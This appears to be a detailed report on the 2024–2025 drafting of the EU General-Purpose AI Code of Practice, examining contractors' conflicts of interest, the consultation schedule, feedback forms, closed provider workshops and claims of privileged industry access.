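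People who had dealt with the contractors told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the contractors managed relations with participants, handled external communications and prepared meetings by collecting questions. Sources also said the consortium would review or summarise the written comments that went into the drafting. Wavestone refused to say which tasks it carried out, citing "a right to privacy with regard to our customers". Intellera and CEPS did not reply.

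Summarising comments is the task that matters most here. Suppose a rights group sends twelve pages on why providers should pay for independent tests, with evidence from other industries. If the summary reads "some participants favour external testing", the chairs learn the group's position but not its reasons, even if whoever wrote the summary meant no harm. How much this mattered depends on whether the chairs also read the original comments. They wrote of a "thorough review" of the feedback on the second draft, but did not explain who did which part.

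The Commission's files contain more detail. In December 2025 Mateus Carvalho, a researcher studying public participation in the drafting, asked the Commission for documents on the tasks of Wavestone and Intellera. His correspondence on AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents, indicates that the Commission held about eight, including the contract, an inception report, progress reports and a final report. Two months later the Commission proposed that he limit his whole request to 15 documents. He objected that this had no basis in EU law and sent a revised list. The Commission then sent him several batches of files.

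### The contractors' ties to model providers

The press reported that Wavestone advised companies on complying with the AI Act but had no model providers among its clients. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl later investigated and found that all three members of the consortium had ties to providers.

Wavestone announced in 2023 that Microsoft had chosen it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. At the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already supporting the AI Office, it received a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award. It also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business. Accenture, a much larger consultancy, bought Intellera in April 2024 and described itself as "a key partner" to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others. Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate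 members of CEPS. Members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year before tax and get access to task forces on EU policy and a say in the think tank's research priorities.

The claim that Wavestone had no providers as clients may have been literally true, because a partner that helps to sell Microsoft's products isn't necessarily paid by Microsoft. It still earns more when those products do well. But Wavestone also advises on the AI Act, so it might gain from a complicated Code that companies would need more help with. Which way its interests lay is therefore less clear than the campaigners suggested. For CEPS, the five companies' fees would come to between €75,000 and €150,000 a year, which is modest for a large think tank, though CEPS probably wouldn't want to lose the money.

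Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that consultancies can hardly be expected to give advice that hurts their clients. They said the EU Financial Regulation, which governs how EU institutions spend money, requires the Commission to reject a contractor if a conflicting interest can affect, or put at risk, its capacity to do the work "in an independent, impartial and objective manner". The framework contract also obliged contractors to prevent conflicts of interest, and the Commission had asked bidders for this job whether they had any.

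The legal test concerns the work under the contract, so a tie to a provider isn't enough by itself to establish a conflict. A firm whose biggest partner is Microsoft could still be impartial if it only booked online meetings, but it would have much more scope for bias if it summarised what Microsoft's critics had written. The test also covers mere risk, so the Commission could reject a bidder without proof of a biased summary. The tasks that insiders described seem to place the consortium somewhere between these two examples, and the case for a conflict depends heavily on how much summarising it did.

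Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa who co-wrote a report on conflicts of interest for the European Parliament, took a similar view. He told the two groups that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that ties do not "necessarily and automatically" amount to a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement was "not illegal" but might be politically or democratically problematic. He wanted to know whether the consortium had declared its ties, and whether the Commission had accepted them or checked independently for a conflict.

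The Commission could have answered those questions in a few sentences, but it had not replied to the two groups when they published their investigation at the end of April 2025. In early June the groups said it had still not answered their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Commission denied the groups' separate claim that technology companies had more access to the drafting than others, but its denial did not address the contractors.

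### The complaint to the Ombudsman

The two groups then took their complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that they would file it on 4 June 2025. It alleged that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules for general-purpose AI. The Commission's tender specifications had ruled out bidders with conflicting interests that might harm their performance of the contract. The groups thought the Commission should reject any consultancy with "a vested commercial interest". This is stricter than the test they had quoted from the Financial Regulation, which depends on how the interest could affect the work. Applied literally, the groups' standard would exclude most large technology consultancies from contracts on technology policy.

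Two earlier cases suggest how the Ombudsman might have approached the complaint. Kroet mentioned a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman warned the Commission about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. This was almost certainly the case about BlackRock, the asset manager the Commission had hired to study sustainable finance in banking rules. According to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been more vigilant in the BlackRock case*, the Ombudsman found no maladministration but thought the Commission should have asked more questions, including about the bidder's motivation and pricing. She also considered the financial rules' definition of a conflict of interest too vague.

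In 2023 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission had assessed the risk of conflicts of interest when it hired a consultancy for a study on competition policy. The consultancy also served companies with an interest in that policy. The Commission at first defended the contract and pointed to its precautions. The contract was eventually terminated, and the Commission issued new guidance on "professional conflicting interests". This was the second warning the Commission had received about this kind of contract before the AI Office needed help with the Code.

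The complaint came too late to change much about the Code. The third draft was already three months old, and the final text followed five weeks later. The Ombudsman's recommendations aren't binding, so even if it had clearly succeeded, the complaint would mainly have affected future contracts.

The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint or announced an inquiry into it. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three ongoing inquiries related to AI, none of them about the contractors. They concern the development of AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and the gaps between the AI Act and the Code, including the one on energy reporting. The Ombudsman may have found the complaint inadmissible or closed it without publishing anything. The Commission does not appear to have said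 whether the consortium ever declared its ties.

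## How a drafting round worked: Working Groups, Plenary and written comments

The drafters published three drafts before the final Code, and each one opened a round of comments. Participants discussed the draft in online meetings and filled in a feedback form, and the chairs drew on both to write the next version. The Commission often counted four rounds, because it treated the work on the first draft as a round too.

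### The four Working Groups

The European AI Office had set out the task of each Working Group in its call for participants.

| Working Group | Task |
|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | What providers should document for the AI Office and for downstream providers, and how they should comply with EU copyright law |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | A list of systemic risks and ways to assess them, including model evaluations and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave |
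| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Technical measures to reduce those risks, including protection of the model and its hardware against intruders |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Company policies and procedures for managing risk, including how to track and report serious incidents |

If a model might help someone attack a power grid, for example, Group 2 would work out how the provider should test for this ability, Group 3 would work out which safeguards the provider should add, and Group 4 would work out who in the company is responsible and what must happen after an incident.

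Group 1's two subjects, transparency and copyright, had much less to do with each other. Someone who knows how to document a model for software companies may know nothing about copyright exceptions. The group had separate chairs for the two subjects but, like the other three groups, only one day for its November 2024 meeting. The AI Office scheduled two meetings for January 2025, one for each subject, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

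The call had also assigned Group 1 the public summary of training content, which matters a lot to authors who want to know whether a company used their work. But the AI Office wrote the template for the summary itself. It left the subject out of the feedback form on the first draft and instead let participants comment on an outline of the template until 31 January 2025.

MediaLaws put the size of each Working Group at about 300 people. Some organisations joined all four groups. The European Writers' Council (EWC), a writers' federation, did so with three representatives, according to *EWC's Position on the GPAI Code of Practice and the Template* (2025).

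### From the first draft to the second

The chairs began work in October 2024 and released a 36-page first draft on 14 November. They called it "light in detail" and explained in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they had not had enough time to produce detailed proposals. They included open questions to show participants where comments would help most.

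The Working Groups met from Monday 18 to Thursday 21 November, one group a day. Monday's group therefore had one full working day to read the draft. According to the European Commission's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the chairs were to report on their progress at each meeting, and a "balanced set" of participants would make spoken remarks. Other participants could ask the chairs questions and answer the chairs' questions in online polls.

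On Friday 22 November the chairs presented the main points to the full Plenary. Written comments were still coming in, so this summary could cover little more than the meetings. But the order helped participants, who could hear what the other groups had discussed before their written comments were due at noon on Thursday 28 November.

The second draft came out on 19 December, 21 days after the deadline for written comments. The chairs had received 354 submissions, or about 17 for each of those days. If the submissions averaged only 1,000 words, the drafters would have had to read about 17,000 words a day while writing the new draft. They also presented their work to the AI Board on 10 December and to members of the European Parliament on 11 December.

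Thirteen people could share the reading, and the copyright chairs didn't need to study comments on cybersecurity. The contractors probably also summarised some of the material. Reading everything in three weeks was therefore possible, but deciding how to handle conflicting comments and agreeing on new wording across four groups was much harder.

In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs wrote that they had reviewed the feedback thoroughly, but that because of the "short timeframe" they had mainly clarified the text and added essential details. Where a passage hadn't changed, they explained, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". They also warned that suggestions they had adopted might not appear in the final Code.

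This was honest, but a group that asked for a stricter rule in November and found the old wording in December had good reason to resend its comment, which gave the chairs more to read. The chairs did prioritize explaining their reasoning in the second draft, which helped participants whose subject they had already dealt with.

### The feedback form

The form was open to participants, Member State representatives and international observers. Each organisation gave one combined answer. The form followed the draft measure by measure, with fifteen items on copyright alone. For each item, respondents chose one of four ratings, from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". They could also explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose a performance indicator. They could skip items that didn't interest them.

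The text boxes for transparency and copyright allowed 2,000 characters each, or roughly 300 words. Most of those for the systemic-risk measures allowed 500, or about 80 words. The systemic-risk part had many more items, so the AI Office may have wanted to keep the total manageable. Still, 80 words is very little space to explain why a particular test for dangerous abilities is unreliable. Respondents could attach documents at the end, and a few general questions on risk assessment had longer boxes. It is not known whether attachments got the same attention as answers in the form.

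The ratings were hard to interpret because a federation representing thousands of translators and a single professor each gave one. The chairs didn't mention the ratings in their opening statements to the later drafts, so they may have used them only as a rough guide to where the problems were.

The European Commission put some questions only to providers. In the transparency part, it asked them which kinds of documentation would cost them most, which they already published, and which they would prefer to keep from the public. It did not ask downstream providers which information they most needed. Downstream providers could write this in the general comment boxes, but the chairs would get comparable answers about the burdens of transparency and only scattered ones about its benefits.

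The AI Office promised to keep responses confidential, which probably made companies franker about their costs. But participants couldn't check or answer one another's arguments unless respondents published them, as COMMUNIA did in *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). For example, if a provider told the chairs that a measure was technically impossible, a university engineer who knew otherwise would not see the claim.

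### The calendar for all three drafts

The AI Office had promised participants two weeks for written comments on each draft. They got at least that much every time.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned publication | Week of 4 November 2024 | No date announced in the call | Week of 17 February 2025 | April 2025, later May 2025 |
| Actual publication | 14 November 2024 | 19 December 2024 | 11 March 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
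| Working Group meetings | 18–21 November | 13–17 January 2025 | Week of 17 March | |
| Plenary | 22 November | 27 January | 28 March | |
| Deadline for written comments | 28 November | 15 January | 30 March | |
| Days for comments | 14 | 27 | 19 | |
| Days from deadline to next text | 21 | 55 | 102 | |

The 27 days for the second draft included Christmas and New Year. Someone who took leave from 24 December to 1 January had 12 working days, compared with 10 for the first draft. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* noted that the second draft was also twice as long as the first and much more detailed. Participants therefore had less time per page than in November, unless they worked through the holidays. This was hardest for the civil society groups that had only one or two people working on the subject.

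The order of events was also worse in January. In November, every group had met at least a week before written comments closed. In January, comments were due on Wednesday the 15th, but the governance group was scheduled to meet on Thursday and the copyright group on Friday, so participants could not use what they learned in those meetings in their written comments. The AI Office could have avoided this with little disruption by moving the deadline to the following week, since the next draft was at least a month away.

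The third draft came about three weeks later than planned. Corporate Europe Observatory described the delay as nearly a month and reported that the AI Office had told participants nothing until the draft arrived. The AI Office had always called its timeline tentative, but a short message would have let people plan their work. The small organisations again had the most to lose, because they might have kept the second half of February free for nothing.

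The delay also gave the chairs their first realistic chance to weigh the comments instead of only sorting them. They had 55 days between the January deadline and the third draft to work through 336 submissions, or about six a day. They shortened and simplified the text, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced an executive summary and an interactive website to make commenting easier.

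Participants had 13 working days to comment on the third draft, the most in any round. On 28 March, two days before written comments closed, the chairs met to review progress on the next version, according to Agence Europe's *Rights holders and authors' collectives concerned about direction taken*. The chairs had already heard from the Working Groups, but participants still writing comments may have wondered how much difference they would make.

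There was no further round for all participants. The chairs spent the next 102 days on the final text, longer than the two earlier intervals combined.

### How many written comments arrived

The chairs reported 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. In response to a request for access to documents, the Commission later listed some of the feedback forms in its files. The approximate numbers are as follows.

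| Draft | General form | Separate form for Working Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 354 | |
| Second | 229 | 150 |
| Third | 158 | 107 |

This list is incomplete. The researcher who requested the documents was interested in systemic risk, and the numbers include no separate forms for Groups 1, 3 and 4, though such forms probably existed. The five numbers add up to 998, while the AI Office's closing message, reposted by CEPIC, mentioned more than 1,600 responses over the three drafts. Forms for the other groups would easily explain the difference.

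If so, 1,600 is the number of forms submitted, not the number of respondents. An organisation active in all four groups could have sent in five forms on the same draft. Responses to the two forms listed for the second draft already total 379, more than the 336 submissions the chairs reported, so the chairs seem to have counted differently. Their figures are the better guide to how many participants commented in writing, and suggest that around 350 organisations and individuals did so on each of the first two drafts.

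From the second draft to the third, responses to the general form fell by 31% and those to the Group 2 form by 29%. Some participants may have been satisfied or had nothing new to add, but others had given up. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. It also quoted an unnamed civil society representative who feared that leaving would only lead to a weaker Code.

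### The online meetings

Participants in a Working Group meeting couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression organisation Article 19 told Corporate Europe Observatory that they could react to a speaker with emojis. They had to submit questions beforehand on Slido, a website for collecting audience questions, where other participants could vote for them. The AI Office normally took the ten questions with the most votes. Some participants said the office sometimes avoided the controversial ones.

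Participants who wanted to speak had to apply for a slot. MediaLaws reported about ten preselected speakers per meeting, or one in thirty for a group of 300. The AI Office wanted a balanced selection, but its feedback form listed eleven categories of participant, so ten speakers couldn't include one from each.

The Working Group meetings had perhaps 140 speaking slots over the whole process. The AI Office counted 18 Working Group meetings and Plenaries, of which four were Plenaries, including the first in September. That leaves 14 Working Group meetings with ten speakers each.

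Most of these restrictions are easy to understand. If 300 people each spoke for two minutes, the meeting would last ten hours. A chat with hundreds of people moves too fast for a chair to follow while listening to a speaker. Voting shows fairly well which questions many people share.

But voting works badly for small groups. If civil society made up 11% of a Working Group of 300, it would have 33 people. Even if all of them voted for the same question, ten questions with 34 votes each would keep it off the list. Industry had many more participants, though they often disagreed with one another. A small group could look for allies, but participants had no full list of who else was in the meeting. The AI Office could have reserved some questions for each category of participant, or answered the remaining questions in writing.

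The rule on speaking slots is harder to defend. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the deadline for requesting a slot sometimes passed before participants had received the document they were to discuss. In November, the AI Office could hardly have collected requests and chosen speakers after releasing the draft, because the first meeting was only a weekend and one working day away. In January it had more than three weeks. An organisation that applies before seeing the draft doesn't know whether it will have anything to object to, so the safest course is to apply every time, which is easier for organisations with staff to spare.

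COMMUNIA, which had a speaking slot in the Group 1 meeting on the second draft, describes a real discussion there. Rightsholders, providers and civil society groups all criticised a measure on lawful access to copyright-protected content, but for different reasons. Rightsholders feared that a duty to make only "reasonable and proportionate efforts" would weaken their protection, while other participants thought it might narrow the exception that allows data mining.

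The chair also answered critics of the rules on opting out of AI training. Under the draft, providers would fully commit to respecting only one technical signal, robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated programs should leave alone. Rightsholders and civil society groups wanted a broader commitment. The chair replied that no other solution was widely used, so a full commitment to anything else wasn't yet possible. COMMUNIA disagreed, but knowing the reason allowed it to propose a workaround, which was to cover future standards as soon as they emerged. If the AI Office kept to its schedule, this exchange took place two days after written comments had closed.

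### Participants' verdicts

Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* is among the most favourable accounts. The non-profit, which several large technology companies founded in 2016, took part in all four Working Groups, commented in writing on several drafts, and found most of its recommendations in the final Code. It called the efforts to respond to feedback "impressive". A committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, was also pleased, and announced in *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Code included several of its proposals.

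The European Writers' Council was also in all four groups, and its political commissioner, Nina George, called the procedure "a pseudo-democratic illusion". In March 2025 it had joined federations of literary translators and journalists in a letter against the third draft, complaining of an "increasingly hectic and still non-transparent consultation process" in which the drafters kept ignoring authors' feedback (CEATL, EFJ and EWC, 2025).

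All these organisations used the same forms and attended the same kind of meetings, but their verdicts largely match how much of what they wanted ended up in the text. The verdicts are therefore weak evidence about the procedure. A satisfied participant can't easily know whether its comment made the difference, since others may have asked for the same thing or the chairs may have planned it anyway. The chairs may also have read the writers' comments carefully and disagreed with them. Published replies to the main arguments would have helped to distinguish these cases.

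The complaints about haste are more convincing, because they came from opposing sides. The European Writers' Council told the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, that the procedure was rushed. Project DisCo, a blog run by the technology industry association CCIA, had also called the first draft rushed and pointed to the late start. At a CCIA event, the lawyer Yann Padova said that reconciling the views of almost 1,000 participants was a major challenge. He wanted the developers' expertise to take priority, which the writers would have opposed.

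In the opening statement of every draft, including the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs wrote that they would need more time for consultation and deliberation. Much of the hurry was due to the legal deadline of 2 May 2025, which the Commission still missed by ten weeks. If the AI Office had expected this delay in December, it could have given participants until the end of January to comment on the second draft.

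## The separate workshops for providers and other closed meetings

Providers of general-purpose AI models could attend the same Working Group meetings and fill in the same feedback form as everyone else. They also met the chairs and vice-chairs in workshops closed to other participants. National governments and the European Parliament had their own meetings with the chairs, and civil society organisations had one near the end of the drafting.

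### Why providers had their own workshops

The European AI Office announced the workshops in its July 2024 call for participants. It justified them by saying that providers were the "main addressees" of the Code under Article 56, since they would rely on it to show that they complied with the AI Act. Article 56 doesn't contain that phrase or mention separate meetings. Its nearest support for them is the unclear distinction in paragraph 3 between participating and supporting. The AI Office could lawfully hold the workshops, but Article 56 didn't require it to.

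There was also a practical case for the workshops. The chairs needed to know what companies already tested, what the testing cost and which measures wouldn't work. A company might not explain this frankly to 300 people, although its main competitors were in the workshop too. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, in which the AI Office let in civil society, which the Act didn't require, and gave providers direct access. This fits press reports from July 2024 of a plan centred on providers, and the workshops may be what remained of that plan.

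Any company the AI Office had recognised as a provider could attend the provider workshops and say at the closing Plenary whether it expected to use the Code. Firms that only built on other companies' models did not qualify. Companies had some reason not to exaggerate in their self-assessments, because claiming to be a provider also meant telling the future regulator that they expected to have a provider's duties.

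The workshops were much smaller than the Working Groups. If about thirty companies each sent one person to a two-hour workshop, each person could speak for about four minutes, compared with 24 seconds in a two-hour meeting of a 300-person Working Group.

### Dates and agendas

The first workshop took place before there was a draft to discuss.

| Stage | Provider workshops |
|---|---|
| Before the first draft | 23 October 2024 |
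| On the first draft | Between 14 November and 19 December 2024 |
| On the second draft | Planned for the week of 20 January 2025 |
| On the third draft | Planned for the week of 24 March 2025 |
| On the final text | 30 June 2025 |

The agenda of the first workshop is the best documented. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice drafting* (2024), it began with a joint opening session and then covered systemic risk in one part and transparency and copyright in another. The chairs led the discussion with prepared questions, some of which they could take from the providers' submissions to the public consultation. Under the Chatham House rule, participants could use what they heard but not reveal who said it.

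When the first draft came out 22 days later, the European Commission named the consultation and this workshop as sources for it. Providers had written only about 5% of the consultation submissions, but they were the only group at the workshop. Their share of the material behind the draft was therefore larger than 5%, though how much larger depends on what the chairs took from the discussion.

The Commission does not seem to have published agendas for the next three rounds, but its timetable shows that in January and March it scheduled the provider workshops for the week after the Working Group meetings. Providers could therefore respond to what they had heard from rightsholders or civil society groups a few days earlier, while those groups could respond to the providers only if somebody told them what the providers had said. By the January workshops, the deadline for written comments (15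 January) had also passed.

The June workshop had a different purpose. According to an internal document cited by Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign*, companies would discuss the final Code and the "benefits of signing" it. Her article, published on 27 June, said the workshop would take place the following week. A timeline in slides by the lawyer Christian Frank (Frank (2025), in *GPAI launch 2 August 2025*) lists the provider workshop on Monday 30 June, an AI Board meeting on Wednesday and a joint closing event on Thursday 3 July. The Commission published the Code a week after the closing event.

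Providers therefore discussed the final Code three days before the closing event. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) may have been referring partly to this when they wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had received "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". They also reported bilateral meetings. Paul Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until that year, and Amin Oueslati worked on AI governance at The Future Society, so both could well have known. But their opinion piece gives no dates, doesn't identify the companies that saw the text and cites no source for the claim. At least one private meeting between a provider and the Commission is documented, the one in January 2025 where Google complained about being outnumbered. It isn't clear whether any of the chairs attended.

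### Which companies the AI Office invited

*AI model providers to begin workshop discussions on EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 11 October 2024) named OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies invited to the first workshop. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl give the fullest account of the invitation list, and found that fifteen of the thirty or so invited companies were from the US. The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which is best known for hosting other developers' models. The groups also named SoftBank, the Japanese investor that works with OpenAI, and two European developers, Mistral AI from France and Silo AI from Finland.

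Those eleven names are only about a third of the list. The two groups called it the "reported" list and did not reproduce it, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published it either. The list also only shows who was invited. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, quoted a stronger version of the finding, that the workshops "included" the fifteen US companies. Most of the large ones probably did attend, since they had a lot at stake, but no public attendance record confirms it.

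### What happened to the minutes

To address the worry that other participants would not learn what was discussed, the AI Office said in the call that it would ensure transparency, for instance by writing minutes of the workshops and making them available to the whole Plenary. In October 2024 it promised "high-level" minutes. On 19 December, eight weeks after the first workshop, the European Commission wrote that minutes "were taken and will be shared". By 29 March 2025 the Commission no longer mentioned minutes on its process page and wrote only that the AI Office "is ensuring transparency into these discussions".

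A month later, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported, citing anonymous sources, that participants had never received the minutes. The Commission's spokesperson rejected the groups' wider complaint about unequal access, but his published reply did not address the minutes.

The minutes do exist. In February 2026 the Commission told the researcher Mateus Carvalho which documents it held on the drafting, and his answer on AsktheEU repeats the list. It includes five documents described as minutes of workshops. Five would match the five rounds of provider workshops. It would also match four of those rounds plus the workshop for civil society, and the list gave only approximate numbers. (The same list includes a document naming all participants, which is what the European Writers' Council had asked for in vain.)

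Carvalho offered to forgo the two lists of participants if he could have the minutes. The Commission then sent him 17 attachments in three messages. Its covering notes don't identify the files, and no public copy of the minutes seems to have appeared.

The AI Office wrote minutes but most likely had not shared them by the end of April 2025, when written comments on the last draft had already closed. The Commission does not appear to have disputed the participants' account or given a date for sending the minutes. Carvalho's request is weak evidence either way, because an outside researcher would have had to ask for the minutes even if every participant had a copy.

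Confidentiality doesn't explain the delay very well. The Plenary's handbook, the Vademecum, included confidentiality agreements, and the AI Office had promised the minutes only to participants. Minutes under the Chatham House rule would not have shown which company said what, but they could still have been useful. If they had recorded that providers thought it unworkable to check the copyright status of datasets obtained from others, a publishers' association could have replied with an example of a company that already did so.

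### Member States, Parliament and observers

The AI Board's subgroup on general-purpose AI was made up of national experts. The chairs presented the first draft at the subgroup's first meeting on 27 November 2024, one day before written comments closed, and spoke to the full Board on 10 December. In December the Commission planned another subgroup meeting for the week of 27 January, but its later timeline put the meeting in the week of 20 January, alongside the provider workshops. The subgroup and the full Board were each due to meet once more in March. The Board met again on 2 July, after the providers had discussed the final text.

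The Board had a good reason for its own channel, because it would later help assess whether the Code was adequate. If several governments thought a passage fell short of the Act, it was much better for the chairs to find out in December than after publication. The meetings also gave companies an indirect route to the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers on the Code that Google and Microsoft had sent to Member States, and one that BusinessEurope had sent to the Swedish ministry in charge of AI policy. Any group could write to its own government, but writing to many governments takes staff.

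The European Parliament had less contact with the chairs. On 11 December 2024 the chairs presented each Working Group's work to a joint group of the internal market and civil liberties committees that monitors the AI Act's implementation. According to Marcelin and Apraxine, the joint group also discussed how the Act fits with other EU laws. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists meetings with the Parliament among the chairs' sources but does not give their number. Article 56 gives the Parliament no part in approving a code, so its members could question the chairs and complain to the Commission but could not block the text.

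The observers from public bodies presumably included some of the government institutes that test advanced models. The Commission's timetable shows no separate meetings for them.

### The late workshops for civil society and downstream companies

Civil society organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own. The AI Office could have arranged one from the start, since the call also allowed workshops on topics "where a better understanding on specific items should be reached". A session on discrimination or access to training data would have fitted that description.

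The first public sign of such a workshop came with the third draft on 11 March 2025, when the European Commission wrote that the chairs were planning extra workshops, for civil society and for downstream companies, to make discussions "even more targeted". The Commission's timeline of 29 March still listed neither workshop.

The civil society workshop took place sometime before the end of April. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 told Corporate Europe Observatory that providers had many workshops but civil society had only one, late in the process, where participants heard that the chairs could now make only small changes. This is one participant's memory, but the message she describes is hard to reconcile with the third draft, in which the chairs asked for comments on every part of the Code, "including both new and unchanged elements". If only small changes were still possible, the workshop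 came too late for the objections civil society groups most wanted to raise, such as those about which risks providers must always assess.

It is unclear whether the workshop for downstream companies took place. These companies had the most practical knowledge of what was missing from the information providers gave them. The March announcement did not mention rightsholders, although the AI Office's feedback form treated them as a separate category from civil society. They may have been invited with civil society, or not at all.

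### How many meetings each group had

The table counts only separate meetings. Every group except the Parliament could also follow the Working Groups and Plenaries.

| Group | Separate meetings on record | First one |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | Five rounds, some with several workshops | 23 October 2024, before the first draft |
| Member States | Six, three of them known only from plans | 27 November 2024, on the first draft |
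| European Parliament | At least one | 11 December 2024, after comments on the first draft had closed |
| Civil society | One | After 11 March 2025, on the third draft |
| Downstream companies | One or more planned | No date published |
| Observers | None | |

The Member States had slightly more meeting dates than the providers, although the chairs' attendance at the Board's July meeting isn't documented. The difference between providers and civil society is larger. Civil society organisations first met separately at least four and a half months after the providers did, and by then the chairs had published three drafts.

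There may have been more than five provider workshops, because the Commission used the plural for the January and March rounds. In its answers to common questions about the final Code, the Commission mentioned feedback from 40 workshops but did not say who attended them. If that figure includes the 18 Working Group meetings and Plenaries, 22 were separate meetings. If it doesn't, all 40 were, and most of them are missing from the public timeline.

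## The complaint that providers had privileged access

By the end of April 2025, the AI Office's timetable had included four rounds of workshops for providers and one for civil society. On 30 April, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation, in which Corporate Europe Observatory argued that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on and used them to get a much weaker Code.

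This complaint claims that providers had more access than other participants, that nothing justified the difference, and that it changed the text. These claims need different kinds of evidence. A timetable can show that one group had more meetings, but showing that those meetings changed a paragraph requires knowing why the chairs rewrote it. One can also accept the claim about access and reject the other two, as a defender of the workshops would.

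### How the two groups investigated

The two groups interviewed people who had followed the drafting and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to Member States. Their named interviewees came from Article 19, the European Writers' Council, the think tank Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) confirms that two of the council's officers spoke to the investigators. Others spoke anonymously, including someone at an AI governance non-profit.

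The published article quotes no interview with a chair or anyone who worked for a provider, so it lacks their first-hand accounts of the provider workshops. Some of its most damaging details, such as that participants never received the minutes, come from unnamed sources. The groups don't mention asking Google or Microsoft for comment.

The two groups were campaigning, so they had more reason to look for requests the chairs had granted than for requests the chairs had refused, but their findings may still be right. The lobby papers are much better evidence than the anonymous quotations because they record the companies' requests in the companies' own words.

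Later criticism adds only limited confirmation. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, repeated the finding about privileged access but cited the investigation for it. They also thanked experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, the two organisations whose staff the investigators had quoted. Much of the published criticism seems to come from a fairly small group of people.

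### More meetings and more staff

The Commission rejected the claim about access. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had been able to engage "through the same channels".

This was true of the Working Groups and the feedback form, and Regnier may have had only those in mind, but it was not true of the whole process. When the European Commission published the second draft, it named the provider workshops alongside the Working Groups as places where stakeholders had given the views that informed the text. Only providers could attend those workshops, so the Commission's own announcements are enough to show that providers had an extra channel.

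Providers could also make more use of the channels that everyone shared. The anonymous source at the AI governance non-profit told the investigators that the big technology companies had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations together, and that these organisations had "felt drowned out". Nobody seems to have counted the staff, but the gap was certainly large. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of multinational companies, estimates that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules, of which the Code was only one.

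Google sent German politicians and ministries six papers about the Code, totalling 130 pages, between October 2024 and February 2025, according to Germany's public lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung*, 2025). The first went to the economics ministry on 23 October, the day of the first provider workshop. Google sent a 102-page paper on 15 January, the deadline for written comments on the second draft. In February it sent shorter papers to the finance ministry, the digital ministry and members of the national parliament.

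None of this was improper, and the register makes these papers easier to examine than anything providers told the chairs in a workshop. But a small civil society group could hardly have done the same, even in one capital.

### The last months before publication

The drafting is least documented between 30 March 2025, the last deadline for written comments, and publication on 10 July. Nemitz and Oueslati's more serious charge is that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings and saw the unpublished text during this period. Unlike the workshops, which were open to any recognised provider, such access would have given those companies an advantage over everyone else, including smaller European providers such as Mistral.

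The charge is plausible but only partly documented. Nemitz and Oueslati published it on 30 June, the day providers were to discuss the final Code at a workshop. Providers probably had some version of the text by then in order to discuss it, ten days before the public did. This supports the claim that companies saw the text early, though all the providers at the workshop would have had that access, not just a few from the US.

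Experts from the Working Groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission was open at first but became distinctly less so around the third draft. After the Code was published, the human rights organisation WITNESS criticised a "closed-doors process conducted with industry" in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*. Both accounts are consistent with the complaint, but neither mentions companies seeing an unpublished text.

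Governments and parliaments, as well as providers, could still reach the drafters during these months. The US government's Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter in April objecting to the Code. In May a committee of the French Senate adopted a critical opinion on the third draft, and the European Commission (2025) later told the Senate that it had passed this opinion to the chairs before they finished. A translators' association could also write to the Commission, but it had no assurance that anyone would forward the letter.

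### Reporters Without Borders leaves

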